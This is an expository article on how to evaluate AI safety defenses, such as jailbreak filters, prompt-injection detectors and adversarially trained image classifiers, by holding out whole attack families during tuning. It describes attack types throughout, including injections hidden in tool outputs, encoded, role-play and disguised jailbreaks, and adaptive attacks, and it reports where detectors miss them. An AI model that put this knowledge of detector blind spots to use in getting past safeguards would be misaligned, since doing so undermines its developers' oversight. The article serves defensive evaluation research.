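# Holding out whole attack families when tuning and testing AI safety defenses

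## Attacks, defenses and three ways to keep test attacks separate

A defense is any trained model, filter, probe, prompt or procedure that developers use to stop attacks on an AI system. (A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activity of a larger model.) Developers test a defense by running a collection of attacks, called an attack suite, against it and counting how many get through. The results matter because safety evaluations help determine whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards ship with it, according to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026).

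Nearly every defense has settings to choose, such as how suspicious an input must look before the defense blocks it, which layer of the model a probe reads, or which saved checkpoint of a filter to deploy. A full set of these choices is a configuration, and tuning means choosing among configurations by comparing their scores. Developers who tune on an attack suite and then publish the score from that suite have picked the configuration that happens to suit those attacks, so the published score will tend to be higher than the defense would achieve against new kinds of attack. Developers can avoid this by keeping some attacks out of every tuning decision, and there are three main ways to do so.

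### An image classifier, a jailbreak filter and an injection detector

Much of the early work concerned pictures. An attacker takes a photograph that a classifier labels correctly and alters it, often too slightly for a person to notice, until the classifier gets the label wrong. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual formal limit, which is that an altered picture x′ counts as an attack on the original x only if D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures how far apart the two pictures are and ε is a small number. Under one common choice of D, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than ε. A typical ε is 8/255, or 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. A standard defense is adversarial training, in which developers generate altered pictures during training and teach the classifier the correct labels for them. Rando, Zhang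 and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that even this narrow problem remains open after a decade of research.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to break its rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a jailbreak filter made of two classifiers. One checks the user's input, and the other scores the model's answer word by word as it appears and cuts it off if the score passes a limit. In an automated test, the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the filter and 14% without it. The filter raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

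Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a successor to the filter in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every conversation and passes the suspicious ones to a second classifier that uses more. They set the second classifier's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They set the first classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks that people had made on the developers' behalf in earlier internal red-teaming. Setting the first threshold this way is tuning on attacks, but it does no harm here because the robustness figure came from a new round of human red-teaming, which turned up five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries.

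Prompt injection differs in that the person using the system may be innocent. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as the description of a calendar event, and an AI assistant that looks up the calendar may obey them. A detector can screen each piece of text that a tool returns before the assistant reads it, but it can also fail by flagging harmless text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) reports that PIGuard, a publicly available detector, gave its maximum score of 1.00 to a banking tool's message confirming a password change. A system that drops whatever PIGuard flags would have failed the task even though nothing malicious had happened.

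### Attack success, detection and false alarms

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal against the defense. It depends on how many tries count as one attempt. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, counts an attack as successful if at least one try works, and lists success on the first try separately. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on leading models, gives the chance of a break within one attempt. The same defense can look much worse when many tries are allowed than when only one is.

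Two other rates are the main measures for detectors. *WAInjectBench* (2025) gives the standard definitions. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the fraction of malicious inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the fraction of harmless inputs that it flags. The detector gives each input a score and flags those that score above a threshold, so both rates depend on the threshold. Lowering it never reduces either rate, and a detector can reach 100% detection by flagging every input.

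Developers therefore often start by deciding how many false alarms they can tolerate. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) define the threshold as τ = Q₁₋α{s(x) : x ∈ C}, where C is a collection of harmless prompts, s(x) is the score of prompt x, α is the tolerable false positive rate, and Q₁₋α is the score that a share α of the collection exceeds. With 1,000 harmless prompts and α = 1%, τ sits just below the ten highest scores. Anthropic describes a similar adjustment as widening or narrowing a "safety margin", and made the margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. A larger margin blocks more harmless requests but gives more confidence that harmful ones are blocked too.

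Detection rates are comparable only at the same false positive rate. Liu tested detectors on 432 injected and 585 harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for AI assistants. The table compares two dedicated detectors with two general language models, Llama and Qwen, which Liu prompted to judge whether a tool output tries to make the assistant do something the user did not ask for.

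| Method | Detection rate, default threshold | False positive rate, default threshold | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama judge | 87.0% | 11.8% | 55.3% |
| Qwen judge | 77.5% | 6.7% | 57.4% |
| PIGuard | 73.1% | 20.0% | 2.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 58.6% | 20.0% | 0.5% |

PIGuard's 73.1% in the first column is close to the Qwen judge's score, but it comes with false alarms on one in five harmless outputs. At a 1% false positive rate, PIGuard catches almost nothing. The ranking of the two judges also reverses at 1%, but this is weak evidence about which is better, because Liu's 95% interval for the Llama judge at that rate runs from 26.6% to 75.2%. A 1% rate allows only about six false alarms among the 585 harmless outputs, so a few outputs with unusual scores can move the threshold a long way. Liu also picked each 1% threshold on the same harmless outputs used in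 the test, which favors every method in the table.

A false positive rate as low as 1% matters because harmless inputs vastly outnumber attacks in most real traffic. With 999 harmless inputs for every attack, a 20% false positive rate means about 200 false alarms per attack, and a 1% rate still means about ten. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that 89.3% of a fine-tuned detector's flags are real attacks when there are nine harmless inputs per injection, but only 7.0% are when there are 999. A detection rate should therefore be reported with its false positive rate. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) do this in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. At a 1% false positive rate, their monitor flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier marks as potentially harmful.

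A small change in the false positive rate can greatly change how often a detector catches a single type of attack. In one of Tehabsim and colleagues' tests, detection of one type rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. The same threshold can also produce different false positive rates on different sets of prompts. When they set one detector's threshold for 5% false positives on a tidy collection of written instructions, the detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model it was protecting.

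Document length can do the same. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector that reads a document in overlapping windows and flags the whole document if any window scores above the threshold. With N windows and a false positive rate of p per window, the false positive rate per document is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ if the windows err independently. For a 2,000-word document with 402 windows and p = 1%, that is 98%.

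### Training, tuning and test data

Training data are the examples a learning algorithm uses to set a defense's internal parameters. Tuning data, which many papers call validation data, are the examples developers use to compare configurations. Test data are the examples used to compute the published score, and they should not influence the defense before then. A researcher who looks at the test score, rewords a prompt and runs the test again has turned the test data into tuning data.

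The example used from here on is invented. A team has a detector with 40 possible configurations, which combine five layers to read, four wordings of an instruction and two checkpoints. Its attack suite has 8 attack families of 500 prompts each, or 4,000 prompts in all. An attack family is a group of attacks that work by the same mechanism or come from the same source, so that training on one helps the defense stop the others (deciding where one family ends and the next begins takes some judgment). The family size is realistic, since about half of the twelve jailbreak families that Tehabsim and colleagues used have exactly 500 prompts. For each configuration, the team sets the threshold at a 1% false positive rate on a separate set of harmless prompts and measures the detection rate on each family. This gives 40 × 8 = 320 detection rates, and the team keeps the configuration with the highest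 average across the eight families.

Suppose the team shuffles the 4,000 prompts and sets a fifth of them aside for testing, as is conventional. About 100 prompts from each family then go into the test set and about 400 are left for training and tuning, so no family in the test is new to the detector. The test measures whether the detector can recognize another prompt of a familiar type, which can be very easy. In one real family from Tehabsim and colleagues' collection, for example, the prompts all make the same underlying request and differ mainly in the string of text at the end.

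In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) compared the two kinds of test by training one detector design with identical settings on two different splits. The detector scored 100% accuracy on a random split. It scored 75.5% when three types of attack were absent from training (encoded text, instructions broken into pieces, and prompts in other languages). Calling every prompt in that second test set an attack would have scored 66.0%.

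The missing attack types may not explain the whole gap, because the two test sets also differ in other ways. In the random split, 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt, while the harder test used new documents and new wording throughout. But new wording alone does not seem to have caused the misses, because in repeat runs on the harder test, the detector caught every attack of the types it had trained on and missed only attacks of the types left out of training.

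The language model underlying a defense may already have been trained on a published attack when a team puts that attack in its test set, and shuffling or sorting prompts cannot fix this. Rando and colleagues note that such a model's training data may span virtually the entire Internet and that developers rarely publish its exact contents. Prior training on a test attack is one form of contamination, in which test attacks, or close copies of them, reach the defense during training or tuning.

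### Three designs and the questions they answer

Leave-one-family-out evaluation tests whether a defense stops a kind of attack that nobody used to build it. Developers build and tune the defense without one attack family, test it on that family, and repeat the process for each family. The invented team would do this eight times, each time using 3,500 attack prompts for building and 500 for testing. An unfamiliar family isn't always hard to detect. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), a detector of attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions still caught 99.98% of attacks, on average, from families absent from both training and tuning.

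Developers use a temporal split to estimate whether a defense will stop the attacks in next month's traffic. They build and tune on data from before a certain date and test on data from after it, so the test contains whatever mixture of old and new attacks actually arrived. Liu's comparison includes a small example of separation by date. The Llama judge's training data end in December 2023, six months before AgentDojo came out, so the judge cannot have memorized AgentDojo's attacks.

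*Will it stop someone who is trying to beat it?* To test this, the developers first freeze every part of the defense. Adaptive attackers, people or programs that design their attacks around this particular defense, then try to break it. The result may be an attack success rate or a dollar cost. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) put the cost of reliably breaking the safeguards of two leading models at under $300 each. Carlini and colleagues consider adaptive attacks the most important part of any paper on a defense, and tests with ready-made attacks "of very limited utility". Liu used only ready-made attacks and therefore treats the detection rates as upper bounds.

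## How tuning on the reported attacks inflates measured robustness

Optimism is the amount by which the chosen configuration's reported score exceeds its expected score on new attacks. When developers tune and report on the same suite, part of the optimism is luck. A detection rate measured on a few hundred prompts will be somewhat too high or too low, and the configuration that scores best usually does so partly because its measured rate came out too high. The rest of the optimism arises because the chosen configuration fits the attack families in the suite. For example, a probe that reads one particular layer may be really better than the alternatives at catching encoded text, but no better at catching anything else.

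Using more prompts reduces the inflation that comes from luck, because random errors average out, but not the inflation that comes from tuning the probe on the reported attacks. Another million encoded prompts would only show that the probe works well on encoded text.

### A formula for the optimism

A short calculation gives the size of each part for the invented team, with its 40 configurations and 8 families of 500 prompts. Suppose that all 40 configurations would catch the same share of attacks, 80%, averaged over every family that attackers might use. Their scores on the suite will still differ. Each configuration does better on some families than on others, in a pattern of its own, and t is the standard deviation of that effect in percentage points. Each single prompt is also either caught or missed, and s is the standard deviation of that outcome. With K families of m prompts, the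 variance of a configuration's average score is

t²/K + s²/(Km)

The family effect averages out over only K families, while the prompt noise averages out over all Km prompts. Families that are equally hard for every configuration don't enter the formula, because they don't change which configuration scores highest.

The team keeps the highest of N scores, so

optimism = E_N × √(t²/K + s²/(Km))

where E_N is the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). For 40 configurations it is about 2.16.

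A detector that catches 80% of prompts has s = 40 points, since each outcome is either 0 or 100 and 100 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 40. The value t = 10 points is an assumption. It means that a configuration that averages 80% will catch between 70% and 90% of the attacks in about two thirds of families. The variance is then 12.5 + 0.4 = 12.9, its square root is about 3.6, and the optimism is about 7.8 points. The team should expect to publish 87.8% for a detector that catches 80% of attacks from new families. Prompt noise alone would give only 1.4 points of optimism.

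The table shows what the team would gain from a larger or more varied suite.

| Attack suite | Total prompts | Optimism |
|---|---|---|
| 8 families of 500 prompts | 4,000 | 7.8 points |
| 8 families of 5,000 prompts | 40,000 | 7.7 points |
| 16 families of 250 prompts | 4,000 | 5.6 points |
| 32 families of 125 prompts | 4,000 | 4.1 points |

Using ten times as many prompts from the same attack families barely reduces the inflation in measured robustness, while spreading the original 4,000 prompts over 32 families nearly halves it.

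Testing on new prompts from the same eight families wouldn't reveal the problem either. On 4,000 such prompts, the chosen configuration's expected score would be about 87.5%, because it really is better on those families. The expected score drops to 80% only on new families.

### When the assumptions fail

The 40 configurations are probably not independent, since two that read the same layer with different instructions will tend to catch the same attacks. If every pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, the optimism shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 would reduce it from 7.8 points to 5.5.

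The configurations are also unlikely to be equally good. If their true detection rates on new families vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the amount by which the winning score overstates the winner's true rate falls to about 4.5 points, and that true rate is about 8.8 points above the average configuration's. Tuning can therefore be worthwhile even though the winning score is too high.

The assumption that the eight families are a random sample of those attackers will use is harder to defend, because attackers look for whatever works. The detection rate on their next family may be well below 80%, and no formula gives the size of that drop. Overlap between families also increases the optimism. If the eight were four pairs of near-duplicates, the team would in effect have four families and an optimism of about 10.9 points. But if the eight families were the only attacks that could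 ever occur, a fit to them would be a real strength, and only about 0.2 of the 7.8 points would be optimism.

The formula also leaves out the effect of training. Training a detector on the eight families raises the scores of all 40 configurations on those families, so the full drop on new families can be larger than the inflation from choosing among the configurations.

A team can estimate t from its own results. In the example, the team can take each of its 320 detection rates, subtract the configuration's average and the family's average, and add back the overall average. The standard deviation of the resulting values is roughly √(t² + s²/m), or 10.2 points.

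### Choices that act as tuning

N should count every configuration the developers compared on the suite, including those they tried by hand and forgot. Different checkpoints, layers and judge prompts all count as different configurations. Many evaluations use two judge prompts, one for a model that decides whether an input is an attack and one for a model that decides whether the attack worked. Rewording either prompt adds to N.

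Setting a threshold at a 1% false positive rate on harmless prompts requires no attack data. But a team that tries 1%, 2% and 5% and publishes whichever gives the most impressive detection rate has tuned on the attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the effect on a single attack type can be large.

If a team tries six defenses and writes a paper about the best, N includes the configurations of all six, which is easy to overlook. Some papers make this kind of choice openly, in preliminary rounds. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) has one round for choosing attacks and another for choosing defenses. The attack round tested candidates on six language models, kept five attacks and dropped a whole category that did worse than plain harmful requests on the more advanced models. Keeping strong attacks makes the final test harder, which reduces optimism in the results. Choosing defenses in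 a preliminary round adds optimism if the final test reuses the attacks they were chosen on.

Automated searches can cover far more than 40 configurations. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2023) covered 19,208 configurations of adversarially trained image classifiers, which took about 50,000 GPU hours. That total counts different attack strengths and training lengths, so it overstates the number of finished defenses a developer would compare. A more relevant figure is the increase from 320 to 2,560 distinct configurations in this study when ordinary training and adversarial training were tuned separately. Separate tuning cut the error on attacked images by up to 43%.

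Optimism grows slowly with the number of configurations compared. E_N is about 2.9 for 320 configurations and 3.5 for 2,560. If the invented team compared 2,560 independent configurations, its optimism would be about 12.6 points, or 1.6 times its optimism with 40. Most of the optimism arises early in the search, and a team that compares just two configurations already has about 2 points.

### Measurements of lucky selection

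In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) measured the effect of luck on 13 small data sets unrelated to attacks. They tested a classifier with only two settings by cross-validation, splitting the data into ten parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the other nine. They compared tuning the settings once on all the data with nested selection, in which they tuned afresh each time without the part reserved for testing. Tuning on all the data gave a lower error rate on every data set, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points. Even a modest bias can be a large share of the error. On a thyroid data set, the error rate was 3.7% when they tuned on all the data and 4.3% with nested selection.

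Heavy tuning can also make the classifier itself worse. Cawley and Talbot tried a version with a separate setting for each input feature. On a heart disease data set with 13 features, the extra settings improved the score used for tuning but raised the error on new data from 16.7% to 22.8%, because the tuning had fit chance patterns in the sample.

The bias also doesn't cancel out when researchers compare two methods tuned the same way. In another common procedure, researchers tune a method on the first five of 100 random splits and use the median settings for all 100. On the heart data, this inflated one classifier's measured performance by 1.01 points and another's by 0.27.

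In adversarial training, the choice of checkpoint can matter as much as the choice of method. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) followed classifiers through training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. They tracked robust error, the share of test pictures that a classifier gets wrong under attack. It reached a low of 43.2% partway through training and climbed to 51.4% by the end. TRADES, a newer training method, had seemed a clear advance because its published robust error was 43.4%, measured at the checkpoint that did best on the test set. When Rice and colleagues picked the checkpoint for plain adversarial training in the same way, with the same network design and attack, they got 42.3%.

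They write that choosing a checkpoint on the test set "leaks test set information", but the leak was tiny. When they chose the checkpoint with 1,000 pictures held out from the training data, robust error on the test set was 46.9%, against 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. We would expect a small difference from the formula, because successive checkpoints make many of the same mistakes and both sets of pictures came from the same collection. They also used the same kind of attack to choose the checkpoint and to report the result. The 0.2-point difference therefore measures luck and doesn't show what would happen with a new attack family.

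### A measurement of fit to the attacks present

The fit to particular attacks can be far larger, as Zimmer and Karame (2025) inadvertently show in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*. They trained image classifiers at different learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the model, and tested them against two kinds of attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker alters pictures until they fool substitute models, then tries them on the target. In a query attack, the attacker tries many alterations on the target itself and watches its outputs. The table gives results for single classifiers on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier still classifies correctly under attack.

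| Learning rate | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy, transfer attack | Robust accuracy, query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 84% | 49% | 15% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.08 | 95% | 0% | 29% |

A team that tested only against query attacks would choose a learning rate of 0.08. Its classifier would have the best accuracy in the table on ordinary pictures and on query attacks, but it would misclassify almost every picture in a transfer attack. A team that tested only against transfer attacks would choose 0.0002 and get about half the resistance to query attacks that it could have had. Neither team would discover its mistake by testing more pictures against the attack it already had, because each figure comes from 1,000 pictures and the sampling error is already small compared with these differences.

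Zimmer and Karame's suggested explanation is that a low learning rate tends to produce a classifier whose outputs change abruptly as the image changes. Alterations built on smoother substitute models would then transfer poorly to it, but an attacker who can query the classifier directly would need only a small alteration to fool it.

They then searched 100 configurations for ones that resist both attacks. The single classifier they recommend had a robust accuracy of 51% against transfer attacks and 30% against query attacks, with 87% accuracy on ordinary pictures. This is a much better compromise than any in the table. But the search and the reported scores used the same two attacks, so the result may overstate how well the classifier would do against a third attack.

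### Weak attacks and overfitted defenses

A score can also be too high because the attacks were weak. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) retested over 50 image classifiers from 35 papers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no adjustment for each defense. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one classifier, and in one case it fell from 64% to zero. Among the 49 classifiers without a random component, it fell by more than 10 percentage points for 13 and by more than 30 for 8.

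Most of the original papers had relied on an attack called PGD, or on weaker versions of it. PGD changes a picture in small steps, each in the direction that most increases a measure of the classifier's error, called the loss. Croce and Hein found that the fixed step size and the usual choice of loss both weaken the attack. If a classifier's outputs are extreme enough, the usual loss barely changes when the picture changes slightly, so the attack has no direction to follow. One classifier still classified 89% of pictures correctly under a gradient attack with the usual loss, but less than 1% when the attack used a different loss.

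That kind of error doesn't require tuning. A team that built a single classifier and tested it once with a broken attack would have published the same inflated number. Croce and Hein's results are therefore mainly evidence of weak attacks and don't show how much of each drop came from choosing configurations on the reported attacks.

A team with a weak suite needs stronger versions of the attacks it already has, while a team with an overfitted defense needs attack families that played no part in its choices. Comparing the chosen configuration with the rejected ones can help a team tell which problem it has. Stronger attacks from the same families should lower the scores of all configurations, but new families of similar difficulty should lower the chosen configuration's score more than the others. In the worked example, the chosen configuration's score falls from 87.8% to 80% on new families,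 while the average of the other 39 stays close to 80%.

Both problems can occur together, and tuning can worsen the effect of a weak attack suite. If some configurations produce the extreme outputs that make an attack fail, they will get the best scores, and the developers will pick one of them. The apparent gain from tuning may then come entirely from the attack failing. Croce and Hein also retested a classifier from Rice and colleagues, and its robust accuracy fell from 58% to 53.4%. That drop is much larger than the 0.2-point difference Rice and colleagues found between ways of choosing a checkpoint. Some of it may reflect a fit to PGD, but the retest can't separate that from PGD's weakness as an attack.

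### Why heavily reused image tests held up

Ordinary image classification provides the best evidence that tuning on a test set does little harm. Researchers had tuned classifiers on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues then built new test sets for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new images was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

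They split the change in error into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

Here L is the error rate, S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the populations of images they were drawn from. L_S − L_D is the effect of tuning on the old test set, L_D − L_D′ is the difference in difficulty between the two populations, and L_D′ − L_S′ is the sampling error in the new test set. This sampling error was too small to explain the drops.

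Recht and colleagues compared old and new classifiers to separate the effect of tuning from the difficulty of the new test sets. Recent classifiers lost the least accuracy, but they should have lost the most if tuning were to blame, because they had more years of it behind them. The best CIFAR-10 classifier dropped from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much simpler one that predated modern networks dropped from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each point of improvement on the old test set went with about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10, and 1.1 for ImageNet.

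Harder images seem to explain the drop in accuracy better than tuning does. When Recht and colleagues used only the ImageNet candidates that human labelers had most consistently matched to their category, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original images. On the main version of the new test set, which matched the original labeling more closely, it was 11.8 points lower. They acknowledge that tuning could still have lowered every classifier's accuracy by about the same amount, which their comparison couldn't detect.

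The formula for optimism also predicts little harm here, because there are no families to fit and the only noise comes from individual pictures. When the best of 100 independent, equally good classifiers is chosen, each with 95% accuracy on 10,000 pictures, the optimism is about half a percentage point. Real classifiers share many errors, so the true figure is probably lower.

This result eases the worry about lucky configurations, but it may not carry over to new attack families. The new photographs came from the same sources as the old ones, whereas a new family can work by a mechanism that no configuration has been tested against. An attack suite with thousands of prompts may still have only eight families, which leaves few over which a configuration's strengths and weaknesses can average out. Attackers also adapt to defenses, whereas photographs don't change in response to a classifier.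 If a slight shift in the choice of photographs can lower accuracy by 11 points or more, a change of attack mechanism could plausibly lower a defense's score by much more.

### The reusable holdout

A team that wants to consult its held-out data repeatedly can limit what it learns each time. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an algorithm for this called Thresholdout. Developers have full access to the training data but can reach the held-out data only through the algorithm. They submit a quantity to check, such as the accuracy of a configuration, and Thresholdout compares its average on the two datasets. If the averages are close, the developers learn only that. If not, they receive the held-out average with random noise added, so that they can't gradually work out the peculiarities of the held-out examples.

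It is easier to see why this helps with a companion algorithm, SparseValidate, which gives yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether accuracy is at least 90%. Ten such answers have at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so the chance that an analysis designed after seeing them will mislead is at most 1,024 times the chance on fresh data. With a large held-out set, the chance on fresh data can be so small that multiplying it by 1,024 hardly matters.

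The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the number of held-out examples, but only while the number of times it detects overfitting by the developers stays below a limit. That limit grows at most with the square of the number of held-out examples. The guarantee also requires that the examples be independent draws from one distribution. Prompts from the invented team's eight families might meet this condition for future prompts from the same families in the same proportions. The guarantee would then limit overfitting to the particular prompts sampled, but not overfitting to the eight families. If the team instead treated each family as one example, it would have at most eight examples, far too few for a useful guarantee.

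### Evidence from language-model defenses

Recent work on language models shows large drops in performance on unfamiliar attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares ten guardrail models, which classify prompts as safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the full test set, 85.3%, but scored 33.8% on new prompts that did not come from public datasets. Its developers may have tuned or trained it on similar public prompts, or the new prompts may have been harder.

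Akhi's comparison of two splits can't measure the effect of choosing among configurations either, because both used the same settings. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, lists overfitting to the attack distribution as a key limitation of adversarial training. It recommends testing with both held-out attacks and attackers who adapt to the defense, but doesn't estimate how much tuning adds to reported scores.

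A search found no 2025 or 2026 studies that isolate the effect of tuning in language-model defenses. Such a study would need to report results for the rejected configurations as well as the chosen one, on both the attack families used for tuning and new ones. The effect of tuning would be how much the chosen configuration's lead over the average configuration shrinks on the new families.

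## Deciding which attacks form one family and checking for leaks

Whether an attack family counts as new depends on how the developers group attacks. They can choose from at least five rules, and under any of them a familiar attack can be mistaken for a new one.

The most natural rule groups attacks by mechanism, so that all prompts that hide a request in a cipher belong to one family. But mechanisms overlap. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 34 published jailbreak methods into seven types. Some types describe how an attack works, such as steering the model over several turns of conversation, while others describe how the attacker finds the prompt, such as having another language model write it. Two nearly identical persuasive stories can therefore fall into different types if a person devised one and a language model devised the other.

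Grouping by generating algorithm takes less judgment, because developers usually know which program produced each prompt. But some algorithms produce much more varied attacks than others. Xu and colleagues estimate that some yield fewer than 10 variants of a prompt for a single goal, while others yield more than 100 that differ in wording and logic. Holding out an algorithm that yields only a few variants may remove little more than one template.

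Developers can also group attacks by the attacker's goal. Liu separates injections that make an assistant do something consequential, such as sending money, from those that give it an unrelated task or change how it answers the user's question. Attackers can use the same trick for all of these goals, so when a detector is tested on a new goal, its training data may already include many examples of the trick.

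Grouping by source dataset is the easiest rule to apply, but published datasets borrow from one another and differ in style as well as attacks. In *PIDS-Bench*, every detector trained for the benchmark scored higher on attacks made from templates than on attacks from real sources. A held-out dataset made from templates could therefore be an easy test, whatever attack mechanism it uses.

Developers often group image attacks by the size and type of alteration. An attack that changes each pixel by up to 8/255 usually works the same way as one limited to 4/255, so holding out the larger size mainly tests resistance to a stronger attack rather than to a new kind of attack.

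### The same prompts under two rules

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, used 10,329 prompts that apply each of 33 jailbreak strategies to each of 313 harmful requests. Developers could group these prompts into 33 families by strategy or 313 families by request.

| Grouping rule | Families | Prompts left after holding out one family | What the remaining prompts still contain |
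|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | 33 families of 313 prompts | 10,016 | All 313 requests |
| Request | 313 families of 33 prompts | 10,296 | All 33 strategies |

If a held-out strategy leaves the request readable, a detector could do well on it by recognizing requests from its training data, without learning anything about jailbreaks. To rule this out, developers can hold out some requests along with the strategy. For example, they could test on one strategy applied to 63 of the requests, and train on the other 32 strategies applied to the remaining 250. That leaves 8,000 prompts for training and 2,266 that they can't use for training or testing.

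### Narrow and broad families

If families are too narrow, close relatives of the test attacks stay in training. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) trained a small guardrail model for Russian and English on eight ways of disguising text, including random capitalization. They tested it on eight, three of which were absent from training: all lower case, all upper case and informal rewording. The two case changes were only nominally unseen, because they are close relatives of random capitalization. The model missed 30.7% of harmful requests disguised by informal rewording, which is not a close relative, and this was the highest miss rate for any disguise.

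Two attacks with the same name can also differ. One of the disguises imitates typing with the wrong keyboard layout. The program that made the training examples handled a few Russian letters differently from the program that made the test examples. An early version of the guardrail missed 67.5% of harmful requests in this disguise. The released version, trained with matching programs and a different mix of disguises, missed 12.5%. Oblakov and colleagues point out that the two versions differ in other ways, so fixing the letter mismatch may not account for the whole improvement.

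If families are too broad, holding one out can remove a whole task from training. A detector trained only on requests for dangerous information won't have learned to flag a hidden instruction to reply in French. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) gives miss rates for Prompt Guard 2, a detector from Meta, on several categories of injection with 30 examples each. The detector missed 10% of injections that spread misinformation and 33% of those involving scams and fraud, but 83% of those that ask for a translation. The 83% miss rate is a failure only if Meta meant the detector to stop such requests.

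Developers should write down what the defense is supposed to flag before they form any families. A held-out family is a fair test if someone who has read that description but never seen the family would know to flag its attacks. Developers can also test the defense with each disguise held out alone, then with all disguises held out together. If the score falls only when all of them are held out, that suggests the defense was relying on similar disguises in the tuning data.

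### Compound attacks

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) describes jailbreaks ranging from single tricks to combinations of several. Xu and colleagues classify an attack that fits several types by its dominant mechanism, which works for a survey but can invalidate a held-out test.

Suppose that 150 of the invented team's 500 role-play prompts also encode the harmful request. If the team labels them only as role-play, they stay in training when it holds out the encoding family. The team should instead label each prompt with every mechanism it uses and hold out all prompts that use the mechanism being tested. Holding out encoding then removes 650 prompts and leaves 3,350 for training. The team should also score the 150 mixed prompts separately, because the detector may catch them by recognizing the role-play.

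### Different names, similar effects inside the model

Attacks with different names may still exploit the same weakness. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery looked for such weaknesses in four chat models in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024). For each type of jailbreak, they recorded a model's internal activity on harmful requests with and without the jailbreak, and averaged the differences to get a vector. The vectors for different types mostly had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

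They then took jailbreaks that had worked and subtracted one type's vector from the model's activity while it responded. For every vector, this cut the average success rate across the types tested from 100% to below 14%, and often to almost nothing. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left the rate at 57% to 71%. This is good evidence that the jailbreaks have something in common, at least in these four models.

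Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found much less in common between attacks. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict from a model's internal activity whether a jailbreak would succeed. The probes were right at least 70% of the time on familiar attacks, and over 80% for three of the five models. The researchers then held out each of the ten most successful attacks in turn. Average accuracy on the held-out attack was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without safety training.

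These findings may be compatible. Different jailbreaks could weaken the same tendency to refuse, which would explain why one vector counteracts many of them. They could still leave different traces in the prompt for a probe to find. If so, developers can't assume that an attack with a different name is new, or that a defense will catch it because its effect is familiar.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, a study of 20 models and 33 attacks presented at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, measures similarity between models, so it is not direct evidence that jailbreaks resemble one another. In the 2025 version, Angell and colleagues gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and found, for each prompt, the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. They counted two models as similar if these sets overlapped. A jailbreak that worked strongly on one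 model tended to work on similar models too. Training a model to imitate another's harmless answers made the two more similar and made jailbreaks transfer better between them.

Old attacks therefore don't count as new in a held-out test just because developers try them on a different but similar model. This is especially true of persona-style jailbreaks, which ask the model to play a character, because they transferred between models far more often than ciphers did.

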